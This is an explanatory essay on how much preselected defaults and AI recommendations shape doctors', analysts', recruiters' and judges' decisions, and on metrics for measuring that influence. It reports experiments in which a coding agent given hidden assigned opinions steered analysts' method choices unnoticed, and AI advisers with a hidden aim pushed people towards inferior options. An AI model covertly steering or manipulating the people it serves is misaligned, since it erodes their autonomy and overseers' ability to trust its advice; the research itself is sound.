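At Michigan, the head of the tonsil service emailed colleagues that the order set was changing but deliberately didn't say how. Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2023) later interviewed 16 of the 20 eligible surgeons, 11 of them trainees, for *Surgeons' Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions*. None had noticed that the default had dropped from 30 doses to 12. Ten of the 16 had written at least one prescription for 12 doses, and several of these wrongly believed that the change hadn't affected how much they prescribed. One senior surgeon accepted that it had affected their prescribing, but "not with my knowledge".

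Some of this is less striking than it sounds, because the interviews took place a year after the change and a surgeon could have noticed it and forgotten. The trainees spend only three months at a time on the service, and those who first arrived after the change had never seen the old default of 30. Six of the 16 hadn't written a 12-dose prescription in that period. It is more telling that surgeons who had written them were wrong about their own behaviour, like the estate agents who denied that a listed price had influenced their valuations.

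Surgeons who didn't notice the change may still have read the number. A surgeon might read "12 doses", find it reasonable and sign, and might have done the same with "30 doses". Several surgeons described something like this. One trainee said the default made them think it was the right amount for the operation, and added, "We're very hardwired to believe Epic." Another said that people working quickly between operations weren't going to override anything. A senior surgeon thought defaults could signal what was appropriate, but mainly to busy trainees and not to senior surgeons. Only five senior surgeons were interviewed, which is too few to tell whether that was true.

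A hospital also can't count on its doctors to report that a default has changed. Michigan's surgeons didn't notice when their default fell by more than half. The Pennsylvania clinicians did react to the platelet test, probably because it caused many extra blood draws.

### From fixed defaults to AI proposals

Every default in the hospital studies was a setting that people had chosen in advance and applied to all patients of a given kind. None of the studies involved AI. Raban and colleagues excluded predictive algorithms from their review because they wanted changes that hospitals could make easily with existing software.

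If surgeons didn't notice a default drop from 30 to 12, they are unlikely to notice when an AI update shortens a proposed course of antibiotics from seven days to six. The AI's change may be even harder to notice, because its proposals already vary from patient to patient and no familiar number disappears. A study of AI proposals would also need a comparison group, since prescribing habits will keep changing for reasons unrelated to the software.

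We can't tell from the hospital studies whether an AI's proposals would have a larger or smaller effect than a fixed default. A doctor who knows that every patient gets a default of 12 has an obvious reason to adjust it for the patient in front of her. An AI that has processed the conversation and the patient's record appears to have made that adjustment already, so she may be more willing to accept its number, which would raise the flip rate. But she may also pay more attention to a proposal that changes from patient to patient than to a number she has seen a hundred times, which could lower it.

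Doctors also have different reasons for trusting a fixed default than for trusting an AI's proposal. One Michigan trainee assumed that much smarter people had put thought and data into the order set. That was correct here, since Chua and colleagues had based the default of 12 on what patients reported taking. Raban and colleagues warn that defaults shift responsibility for deciding on appropriate care to the system's designer. A fixed default at least has a designer who considered the actual number and can be asked about it. When an AI drafts an order for nine days, quite possibly nobody considered nine days for such a patient before the doctor signed.

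An AI's mistakes may also be harder to find than those of a fixed default. A bad default repeats the same mistake, so the Pennsylvania clinicians could trace their extra blood draws to one setting and have it reversed. An AI that proposes slightly too long a course for some patients and slightly too short a course for others might leave the average unchanged. The monthly totals would then look normal, and there would be no single setting to correct.

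To measure the difference between fixed and tailored proposals, a hospital could give half of its doctors the same default for every patient and the other half an AI's proposal for each patient. In cases where five and seven days are both acceptable, it could choose between them at random in both groups. If the flip rate were 70 points for the doctors with the AI and 40 for the others, tailoring the proposals would have made doctors more willing to accept a randomly chosen number.

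## How far do people follow AI recommendations in experiments?

Some experiments with AI advice have found larger effects than hospitals found for preselected orders. The flip rate was 72 points for professional analysts advised by an AI agent, compared with 52 for platelet counts, and the figures from a résumé-screening experiment imply about 81. But judges who were given a computed risk score for people under arrest decided much as they did without it. Some of this difference arises because each team chose to vary different things.

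### An agent with an assigned opinion

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume an expert who hands work to an AI agent still decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Herdağdelen and colleagues tested this assumption on 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each analyst spent about an hour working with Claude Code, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

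The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative that had offered its members a subsidised advice service. About 40% of the members had enrolled, and the board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光* (2026), the board would extend the service if productivity rose by about 3% to 4%, but it hadn't defined productivity. The analysts therefore had to make four decisions about method before making a recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the two defensible options for each.

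| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time in enrolled and other farms | Compare levels, adjusting for other differences |
| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms | All members |
| How to weight farms | Equally | By production |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | Discontinue it |

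Each choice of method could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to carry it across the board's threshold.

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts suspected that the agent's opinions were assigned.

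On the four questions of method, analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, which gives the flip rate of 72 points. If nobody defied the agent, it decided 72% of these questions. With about 200 decisions, the margin of error on the flip rate is roughly 10 points, or somewhat more if each analyst's four decisions tend to be similar. The low end of that range is still more than twice the 27-point average for ordinary defaults.

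KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side in 77% of decisions. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many analysts probably had no opinion yet, so the agent was often giving them one rather than changing their minds.

The agent did sometimes change people's minds. When it opposed a side the analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60% of the time. This was 53 points more often than when the agent agreed, so about 7% switched even with its support. The 53-point difference is also a flip rate, because analysts who had declared for option A ended up choosing it about 93% of the time if the agent favoured A and 40% of the time if it favoured B.

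The flip rate of 53 points among analysts who had already taken a side is striking, but it rests on few cases. If the agent spoke first in 77% of decisions, analysts took a side first in at most about 46 decisions, and the agent would have opposed them in about half of those. The lower rate also doesn't prove that stating a view protects people from influence, because analysts may have spoken up mainly on questions they cared about, where they would have been harder to sway anyway.

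### A small effect on the recommendation?

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a much smaller effect. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option when the agent favoured it, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.069). Each analyst made only one recommendation, so the estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with no effect or with one twice as large. Some analysts may also have avoided the choice by recommending a one-year trial instead.

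The agent had less direct influence at this point, which makes sense because the analysts already had an estimate and the board's threshold, and comparing the two largely settled what to recommend. Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent's opinion led people to make recommendations that contradicted their own estimates. The difference was 23 points, but with p = 0.110 it could easily be due to chance.

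However, the estimate came from the answers to the four questions of method, which the agent had strongly influenced. The four coin flips on those questions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. An employer that randomised only the final recommendation would therefore have missed most of the agent's influence on it.

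The 82% is less certain than the 86%. It comes from an exploratory analysis, and because four coin flips have 16 possible combinations and there were at most 50 recommendations, some of the fit could be luck. But the mechanism is easy to understand. If the agent persuades an analyst to use a measure that lowers the estimate from 5% to 2%, the agent can influence the recommendation without mentioning it.

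### What the analysts believed

After the task, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, quoted by 新智元, overstates the case in calling this classic subconscious manipulation. The agent made honest arguments openly, and the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. Someone who hears a good argument from a colleague and later uses it in a report hasn't necessarily been manipulated, even if she forgets to mention the colleague. The analysts' answers were justifications, which normally give reasons for a choice without saying where those reasons came from.

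The analysts' reasons depended on a coin flip. An analyst who wrote a convincing case for weighting every farm equally might well have written an equally convincing case for weighting farms by production if the coin had landed the other way. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. Either way, the outcome depended on the agent's opinion, so the decision counts toward the AI's share.

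The 52% is easier to defend than it looks. The question was about the final recommendation, where the agent's direct effect was smallest. An analyst who compared an estimate with a threshold and drew the obvious conclusion did take that last step herself, though she might not have considered how much the agent had contributed to the estimate.

Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else, so confidence did not show who had followed it either. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

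### Would an ordinary agent have as much influence?

The hidden instructions probably exaggerated the effect, because people don't normally tell a coding agent to argue for one side of a statistical question. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. Without the instructions, it might have described both options, and analysts would then presumably have followed it less often.

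But an ordinary agent can also influence a decision without arguing for anything, simply by picking a measure and writing the code. An analyst who doesn't realise there was a choice can't override it. It isn't obvious which of these would happen more often in practice, so the flip rate with an ordinary agent could be lower or higher than 72 points.

Ordinary agents have consistent preferences. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigned opinions, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Different analysts got different advice in the trial, but most would get the same advice in everyday use.

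Suppose that analysts working alone would split evenly on each of the four questions of method, and would answer each question independently of the others. Any particular combination of answers would then appear in one analysis out of 16, or about 6%. If the analysts all used an agent that always favoured the same four options, and followed it 86% of the time on each question, 55% of them would choose all four of those options. A board that commissioned five separate analyses might see three agree on every point and take this as independent confirmation. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the researchers warn of such a false consensus, and of reviews of AI safety losing their independence in the same way.

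The trial was also limited to one task with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. A specialist in agricultural economics would probably have had firmer views on how to measure productivity. Nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years' professional experience in analysis, although all had passed a test of causal inference.

The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 analysts had begun. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most impressive answer. Late registration can hardly explain the 86%, because that figure is a simple count and chance alone would have given 50%. It is more of a concern for the weaker results, such as the 17 and 23 points.

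### Fewer errors with the agent

Another 11 analysts did the task without AI. IT之家 reports that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it.

These percentages correspond to six analyses out of 11 and three out of 50. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. However, 新智元 reports that the people behind the 11 analyses chose to work without AI, so they weren't randomly assigned. People who decline an AI's help may differ from those who accept it in their skills, their habits or how much they care about the task. The comparison therefore can't show how much the agent itself reduced errors, though an agent that writes competent code probably made some difference.

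If the agent did prevent errors, the employer faces a trade-off. The analyst who uses the agent is less likely to make a mistake, but also decides fewer of the questions on which experts may reasonably differ. A reviewer who checks the finished report and every line of code for mistakes won't detect that the analyst decided fewer questions, because both options on each question were defensible.

The employer might also care more about one than the other. If the cooperative just wants a sound estimate, it may be happy to let the agent choose how to weight the farms. But if the board thinks small farms should count as much as large ones, it should probably choose the weighting itself before the analysis starts.

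### Choosing between equally qualified applicants

In the résumé-screening experiment described in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), more than 500 people chose the best set of candidates for one of 16 occupations. Some had no AI. Others saw recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured candidates by race, either in line with common stereotypes about who does which job or against them. The rest saw recommendations chosen at random from equally qualified candidates.

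Without AI, people chose mostly white candidates 49.3% of the time and mostly non-white candidates 50.7% of the time. When the AI favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, people chose mostly white candidates 90.4% of the time. When it favoured non-white candidates, against the stereotype, people chose mostly non-white candidates 90.7% of the time and mostly white candidates 9.3% of the time. The flip rate is the difference between 90.4% and 9.3%, or about 81 percentage points.

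The 49.3% average without AI could arise if people had no preferences, or if half of them always favoured white candidates and the other half never did. The other two results rule out the second explanation, because at most about one choice in ten went against the AI in either direction. Very few people can therefore have had a preference strong enough to outweigh its recommendation.

People also followed the AI as readily when it contradicted racial stereotypes as when it reinforced them. This is a little surprising, since people's existing wishes usually affect how easily a nudge sways them. The participants may have had no strong prejudice about these candidates, or they may have looked mainly at the recommendation and paid little attention to who the candidates were. If the second explanation is right, a company couldn't rely on its recruiters' good intentions to filter out a biased AI's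 recommendations.

Wilson and Caliskan see a serious threat to people's ability to decide for themselves. Their results support attributing a large share of such hiring decisions to the AI, but two features of the experiment probably made that share larger. The candidates were closely matched, so participants lost little by following the AI. Nobody was hired or rejected, so participants also had less reason to read the résumés than a recruiter who will work with the new hire for years.

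### Judges with a risk score

Judges have stronger reasons to care about the outcome. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person until trial and on what conditions. Many American courts estimate whether the person will miss a court date or be arrested again with a score called the Public Safety Assessment. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2020) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that gave the judge the score in some cases and withheld it in others.

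Providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The preliminary data suggested, but did not establish, that the score led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men it rated as risky.

The trial varied whether the judge saw a score, not what the score was, so it doesn't show that judges resist algorithms more than analysts and recruiters do. The overall effect of showing the score can be small even if the AI's share of the decisions is large. The score may usually match the decision the judge would have made anyway, in which case showing it changes little. Where the two differ, the changes can go in opposite directions and cancel out.

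Suppose a judge handles 1,000 cases and would release 700 people without seeing a score. The score disagrees with her in 200 cases, favouring detention for 100 people she would have released and release for 100 she would have detained. If she follows the score in half of each group, she detains 50 people she would have released and releases 50 she would have detained.

| | Without the score | With the score |
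|---|---|---|
| People released | 700 | 700 |
| People detained | 300 | 300 |
| Decisions that the score changed | – | 100 |

The score changed 10% of the decisions, but the number of releases is the same in both columns because the changes cancel out. If somebody swapped the score in the cases where the judge and the score agree, and the judge also gave way half the time there, the flip rate would be 50 points. A researcher who compared only release rates would report no effect. In Dane County, there were hints of milder decisions for women and stricter ones for some men, which might reflect this kind of cancelling, but they are too weak to show that it happened.

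Wilson and Caliskan's fourth group shows how the same thing could happen in hiring. If an AI picks at random among equally qualified candidates and people follow 90% of its recommendations, they will still choose mostly white candidates about half the time, as people did without AI. Comparing only these two groups by the candidates' race could suggest that the AI had no influence. The biased AI's influence was visible because its recommendations always leaned in one direction.

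The small effect in Dane County may also mean that the judge mostly ignored the score. Comparing cases with high and low scores wouldn't show whether the judge did, because the scores aren't assigned at random.

A later randomised trial of the same assessment, in Utah, collected better information because the researchers could see everything the judges had in front of them. *Triage Score* (2026) uses this trial to model how judges decide, taking the whole file into account. It then estimates how good the results would be if judges decided alone, if judges decided with the score, or if the score decided alone.

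These estimates measure how good the results are, not the AI's share of the decisions. Even a complete record of what the judge saw can't fully replace changing the score, because identical files always get identical scores.

### Other reasons for the contrast

The difference in design can't explain everything. In the résumé experiment, adding a biased AI moved people's choices by about 41 points compared with no AI, so having a recommendation can matter a great deal when the AI consistently pushes one way. Judges may really be less willing to follow recommendations, for several plausible reasons.

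*Stakes.* A judge who detains somebody needlessly may cause that person to lose a job, and a judge who releases somebody dangerous may face press coverage. By contrast, the analysts' cooperative and the candidates' jobs were fictional. People may take more care when mistakes hurt someone, but high stakes don't guarantee careful checking. Bongiovanni and colleagues found that doctors followed a preselected painkiller order about as often for patients at risk from the drug as for everybody else.

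Judges have expertise in bail decisions, while the analysts were new to farming. Someone who has handled thousands of similar cases already has her own answer before she sees the score. But in the analysts' trial, IT之家 reports, none of research experience, education, self-rated expertise or lower trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. With only 50 people, all of whom had passed the same test, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect of experience.

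Experts did behave differently in another experiment, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), in which 20 professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent on a company's data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent produced, so they completed less of it.

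These findings are compatible. Expertise helps people recognise an invalid solution because they know what a valid one looks like. It helps much less when both options are valid, because an expert who checks the agent's suggestion carefully will find nothing wrong with it. She would notice the agent's influence only if she also asked what she would have done without it.

*Persuasion.* The analysts' agent gave reasons and could reply to objections, whereas a risk score gives a judge who disagrees with it no argument to answer. Sabour and Liu's experiment shows that conversation can move people even towards bad choices. Nonalgorithmic reports that 233 participants rated their options before and after talking to one of three AI advisers. Compared with a neutral adviser, those with a hidden aim to promote inferior options shifted preferences towards those options by up to 38 percentage points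 in financial scenarios and up to 20 in emotional ones.

But arguments can't be the whole explanation. Wilson and Caliskan's simulated AI had a higher flip rate, though it gave positive or negative recommendations without anything like the analysts' hour of conversation. A recommendation without an argument can sway people because the AI endorses an option, and a weak argument could make them less willing to follow it.

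*How close the options are.* People followed the AI most when they had least reason to prefer one option over the other. The flip rate was about 81 points for equally qualified candidates and 72 for two defensible methods, while the shift was at most 38 when one option was clearly better. Judges also often face easy cases, such as someone with no record arrested for a minor offence, in which no score is likely to change the outcome. The experiments differ in too many other ways for this ordering to prove anything, but it fits how doctors responded to default opioid quantities, which influenced them most when close to what they would have prescribed anyway.

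Researchers could separate these explanations by giving judges old case files with the names removed. In borderline cases, one coin flip would decide whether the file showed a moderately higher or lower score, and a second would decide whether the judge also saw a written argument for that score. The flip rate would show how far judges follow the score when the score itself changes, and the second coin flip would show how much the argument adds. The judges' answers couldn't send anyone to jail, so the experiment would harm no one. But the judges would know this, so the experiment would leave out the stakes of a real decision.

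## What do the other proposed metrics count?

Most experiments on AI advice ask a person for an answer, show her the AI's, and let her revise her own. They don't vary the AI's proposal. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of whether people follow an AI when they should, and 20 of them used this two-step design. It records a person's answer to each question before and after she sees the AI's, and researchers have built many metrics from those two answers. Some of these metrics have the same name but count different things, and most don't measure the share of decisions the AI makes.

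### Before and after the advice

For numerical answers, the usual metric is the *weight of advice*:

(final answer − first answer)/(advice − first answer).

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first answer toward the advice. If a doctor first writes seven days, sees the AI propose five and settles on six, she has moved half of the way, so her weight of advice is 0.5. Zero means she ignored the advice, and one means she adopted it in full. The metric predates AI, and *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combines 129 independent samples. The typical average is 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, so people mostly stay closer to their own first answer than to the advice.

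Weight of advice is the fraction of the distance from her first answer to the advice that a doctor moves. If that fraction is always the same, it equals her pass-through. But measuring it requires a first answer, which ordinary ordering software doesn't collect, and writing one down may make her want to defend it. Like an average pass-through, an average weight of advice of 0.3 doesn't show whether everybody moved a little or a few people adopted the advice in full.

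The ratio can take extreme values when the first answer is close to the advice, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns. Suppose a valuer puts a house at £300,000, the AI says £301,000, and she then remembers the new roof and settles on £305,000. Her weight of advice is 5. If nine colleagues each have a weight of 0.3, the average for all ten is 0.77. Researchers often change values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, as *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* did with 2.67% of its observations. With that correction, the valuers' average is 0.37.

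The formula divides by zero when a person's first answer equals the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI advice in pathology, lists this among the metric's limitations. The usual solution is to drop such cases, which does little harm if people's first answers rarely match the AI's exact number. In the parking office, staff would have chosen the proposed answer 94% of the time anyway, so this would exclude nearly every case.

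Some versions of the formula also ignore the direction of the change. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses absolute values. A doctor who first chooses seven days, then changes to nine after the AI proposes five, therefore scores 1, the same as a doctor who changes from seven to five.

For a choice between two options, people can only switch or stay, so researchers use the *switch rate*:

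cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer/cases in which her first answer differed from it.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. When they disagreed, they switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Across all disagreements, that gives a switch rate of about 29%.

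Campagner and colleagues divide the switches by all the AI's recommendations, which would give a much smaller number for the same data, about 10%. They call the result "deference strength" but note that others call it the switch fraction. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) counts advice as accepted only when a participant changes an initial choice to the recommended option, so its "acceptance" is a very different measure from the acceptance rate in a log.

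A low switch rate may partly reflect people's attachment to their first answers. Berger and colleagues looked at cases where the AI was right and a person had first given a different answer. That person switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time after seeing its advice, while another person who had not seen the advice chose the AI's answer 71% of the time. People who see the AI's proposal before forming a view have no first answer to defend, so they might follow it much more often than the switch rate suggests.

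Researchers can avoid asking for a first answer by estimating baseline agreement from a separate group who never see the AI, but this works only if the two groups are alike. The switch rate is then the fraction of unwanted proposals that people accept, which was 17% for the parking staff.

When baseline agreement is high, a small error in the baseline changes the estimate a lot. If the parking staff's true baseline is 93% instead of 94%, their switch rate is 29%, and if it is 95%, the rate is zero. In the housing office, where baseline agreement is 60%, a one-point error barely changes the estimate.

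### When somebody knows the right answer

None of these metrics measures whether the person was right to follow the AI. *Appropriate reliance* means following good advice and rejecting bad advice, so measuring it requires knowing the correct answer. When a person's first answer differs from the AI's and one of the two is right, there are four possible results.

| First answer | AI's proposal | Final answer | Result |
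|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Followed good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Ignored good advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Resisted bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Followed bad advice |

Raees and Papangelis credit Schemmer and colleagues with turning these into two rates. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which people followed good advice, out of those in which they needed it. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which they resisted bad advice, out of those in which the AI contradicted a correct first answer. In Berger and colleagues' data, the rates are 34% and 80%.

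Ten of the 22 studies in the review used a simpler version that ignores the first answer. It counts every wrong answer that matches a wrong proposal as overreliance, including mistakes the person would have made alone.

A person can score perfectly on both rates while the AI's share is still substantial. Suppose a housing officer gets 70% of cases right by herself, always follows good advice and always resists bad advice. She also keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it. The proposal makes no difference in the 70% of cases she gets right by herself. In the other 30%, her final answer is right exactly when the AI's proposal is right. The AI's share is therefore 30%, even though she never relies on it inappropriately.

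Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgements have no clear benchmark for a correct answer. Neither does the choice between five and seven days of antibiotics when both are defensible. Appropriate reliance therefore has no meaning in the cases where employers can safely swap proposals. An employer who wants to measure both how often the AI decides and how often people catch its mistakes will have to use different cases for each.

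The review also describes a "dominance" approach, from Cabitza and colleagues, which asks whether technology pushes people towards better or worse decisions. Campagner and colleagues, with Cabitza among them, express it in several metrics:

- *Dominance strength* is the number of answers people change after seeing the AI's, divided by the number of recommendations.
- *Dominance orientation* is the number of changes to a right answer minus the number to a wrong one, divided by all changes. It runs from −1 to +1.
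- The *influence index* is the agreement between the final answers and the AI's, minus the agreement between the first answers and the AI's, with both figures corrected for chance.

These metrics have been applied to four medical studies with simulated or purpose-built AI. In two of the studies, the doctors agreed with the AI about equally often but changed their answers at very different rates.

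| | Knee MRI scans | Spine X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 71% | 72% |
| Answers changed after seeing the AI's | 6% | 24% |
| Answers changed to the AI's | 3% | 19% |
| Influence index | 0.00 | 0.27 |

Judged by acceptance rates alone, the two AIs would seem equally influential. The X-ray figures are imprecise because they come from only 84 decisions, made by seven orthopaedists each judging twelve images. But the difference between 6% and 24% is hard to attribute to chance alone.

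About half of the changes in the MRI study did not end at the AI's answer. If radiologists moved away from the AI as often as towards it, the two movements would cancel out and the influence index would be zero. The flip rate has the same weakness when some people defy the proposal.

Campagner and colleagues also propose a measure of *appropriate influence*, but its results are hard to interpret. It equals 1 − (1 − *R*)/(1 − *E*), where *R* is the fraction of cases in which people relied on the AI appropriately and *E* is the fraction expected by chance. In the X-ray study, the odds of a correct diagnosis doubled after doctors saw the AI's answer, yet appropriate influence was −0.22, which is worse than chance.

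Part of the reason may be how the measure treats confidence. When doctor and AI are both right from the start, the case counts as appropriate only if the doctor becomes more confident. The chance calculation assumes confidence rises half the time and falls half the time. Many already confident doctors presumably gave the same rating twice, and each of those cases would lower the score even though nothing went wrong.

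### Telling cases apart and leaning towards yes

A person can make the same number of mistakes with an AI as without it, but different kinds of mistake. Suppose a housing officer reviews 100 applicants who qualify for priority and 100 who don't. Working alone, she approves 70 of those who qualify and 10 of those who don't. With an AI's recommendations, she approves 90 and 30. She makes 40 mistakes both times, but alone she wrongly refuses 30 people and wrongly approves 10, while with the AI she wrongly refuses 10 and wrongly approves 30.

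*Signal detection theory* separates her ability to tell the two groups apart from her readiness to say yes. The hit rate, *H*, is the fraction of qualifying applicants she approves, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the fraction of the others she approves. *Z* converts each rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Her sensitivity is

*d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*),

and her threshold for saying yes is

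*c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

In the example, *d′* is 1.8 with and without the AI, while *c* falls from 0.38 to −0.38. With the AI, she is no better or worse at recognising who qualifies, but she needs less evidence to approve somebody.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for shifts like this among 290 people in Britain. Participants saw 16 words at a time and judged whether a given theme linked some of them. They did ten practice rounds with feedback and ten without. Some had no AI. Others got a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

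Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. People who saw a bare recommendation had a threshold 0.19 lower than people with no AI, and adding an explanation increased the difference to 0.34. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same threshold as those with no AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw the bare recommendation.

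Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but it could also be a correction. The baseline threshold was about 1.2, which means people were very reluctant to say a theme was present, and the recommendations moved them somewhat closer to a neutral threshold of zero. Whether that is good depends on whether missing a theme is worse than reporting one that isn't there. Either way, an employer who measured only accuracy would have missed the change.

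Their conclusion that experts are just as susceptible is weaker. The participants were lay people who differed in how much they knew about the task, and this knowledge predicted sensitivity but not the threshold. To show that knowledge gives no protection, a different comparison would have to find that recommendations moved knowledgeable people as far as everyone else.

A shift in the threshold also doesn't measure the AI's share of the decisions. If the AI recommends approval in half of the cases and refusal in the other half, it can lower the officer's threshold in one half, raise it in the other, and leave the overall threshold about the same. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) avoid this problem by calculating a separate threshold for each of the AI's two possible answers. If the two thresholds are the same, the person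 is ignoring the AI, and the further apart they are, the more weight she gives it.

The method applies to advice as well as cases. If accepting good advice counts as a hit and accepting bad advice as a false alarm, the rates of 34% and 20% in Berger and colleagues' data give a *d′* of about 0.4 and a *c* of about 0.6. These values indicate that people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take any, which agrees with Berger and colleagues' own model.

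### How much uncertainty the AI leaves

Douer and Meyer's main proposal uses information theory. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure a person's causal responsibility as the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the automation's output is known, divided by the total uncertainty:

responsibility = *H*(*Z*|*Y*)/*H*(*Z*).

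*Z* is the outcome and *Y* is what the automation proposed. *H* now stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, calculated as −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible outcome. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. Responsibility is zero if the proposals fully determine the outcomes and 100% if the outcomes are independent of the proposals.

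Suppose a coin flip picks the proposal in each of 100 decisions between A and B. People choose each option 50 times, and 86 of their choices match the proposal, the same rate as in the trial with analysts. The flip rate is then 72 points. If nobody defies the AI, 72 decisions depend on the proposal and people decide the other 28, which are 14 overrides and 14 cases in which the coin happened to land on what the person wanted.

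For the entropy measure, the total uncertainty is one bit because the outcomes split evenly. Somebody who knows the proposal can predict the choice with 86% confidence, which leaves

−0.86 log₂ 0.86 − 0.14 log₂ 0.14 ≈ 0.58 bits.

People's responsibility is therefore about 58%, twice the 28% that the flip rate leaves them. The two measures agree only at the extremes.

| Choices that match a coin-flip proposal | Left to people, by flip rate | Left to people, by entropy |
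|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 50% | 81% |
| 86% | 28% | 58% |
| 95% | 10% | 29% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Both figures are correct. The 28% is the share of decisions that would have come out the same whatever the AI proposed. The 58% measures how much an outsider who has seen every proposal still doesn't know about the outcomes. Even a few overrides leave a lot of uncertainty, because the outsider can't tell which proposals people will override. A hospital that wants to know how many prescriptions would change if the AI proposed something different needs the flip rate.

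Without random proposals, the entropy measure can understate people's share of the decisions. Suppose parking staff never see the AI's proposals but reach the same answer in 94% of cases because both work from the same file. If outcomes and proposals split evenly, the formula gives the staff 33%, although they made every decision. Douer and Meyer describe their measure as a person's "unique" contribution. In that sense 33% is reasonable, because the AI could have replaced the staff with little change in the results, but the figure doesn't show who decided.

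With a fixed default, the formula makes the opposite error. When the Pennsylvania hospital preselected a platelet count for every transfusion, the proposal never varied, so knowing it didn't help predict which doctors would keep the test. The formula would give the doctors 100% of the responsibility, even though about half of their orders depended on the default.

The measure handles defiance better than the flip rate. If someone always does the opposite of what the AI proposes, her choices are perfectly predictable, so her measured responsibility is zero. This is right in the sense that the proposal determines every outcome.

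Douer and Meyer tested the model on 60 students who sorted rectangles into long and short, as if inspecting factory goods, with the help of a red or green light. Students who were poor at the task but had an accurate light would have had 12% of the responsibility under the best strategy, but they took 46%. The students and the light together had a sensitivity of 2.0, while the light alone had 2.3, so the students would have done better by copying it. A large human share of responsibility can therefore come from people adding their own mistakes.

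The 2018 paper applies the model to weapons that select targets and need some human involvement. It finds that responsibility is the same whether the weapon waits for a human to authorise an attack or goes ahead unless a human stops it. But this result follows from assuming a perfectly rational operator and ignoring time. The evidence on defaults gives good reason to expect real operators to let an attack proceed more often when this requires no action.

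The formula also assumes that people's behaviour is stable, so a reviewer who is still learning how much to trust an AI has no single score. *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer) extends the approach to decisions that change over time. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adapts it to past events, including a single interaction.

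### Asking people about the influence

The easiest metric to collect is the fraction of people who say the AI influenced them. It needs only a questionnaire, but to answer it, people have to judge what they would have decided after a different proposal, which they have never observed.

The classic evidence is Northcraft and Neale's 1987 experiment, in which listing prices swayed both estate agents and students, though most of each group denied it. According to interest.co.nz, 81% of the agents and 63% of the students said the listing price had no effect on their estimates, so the contrast was less sharp than agents denying the influence and students admitting it.

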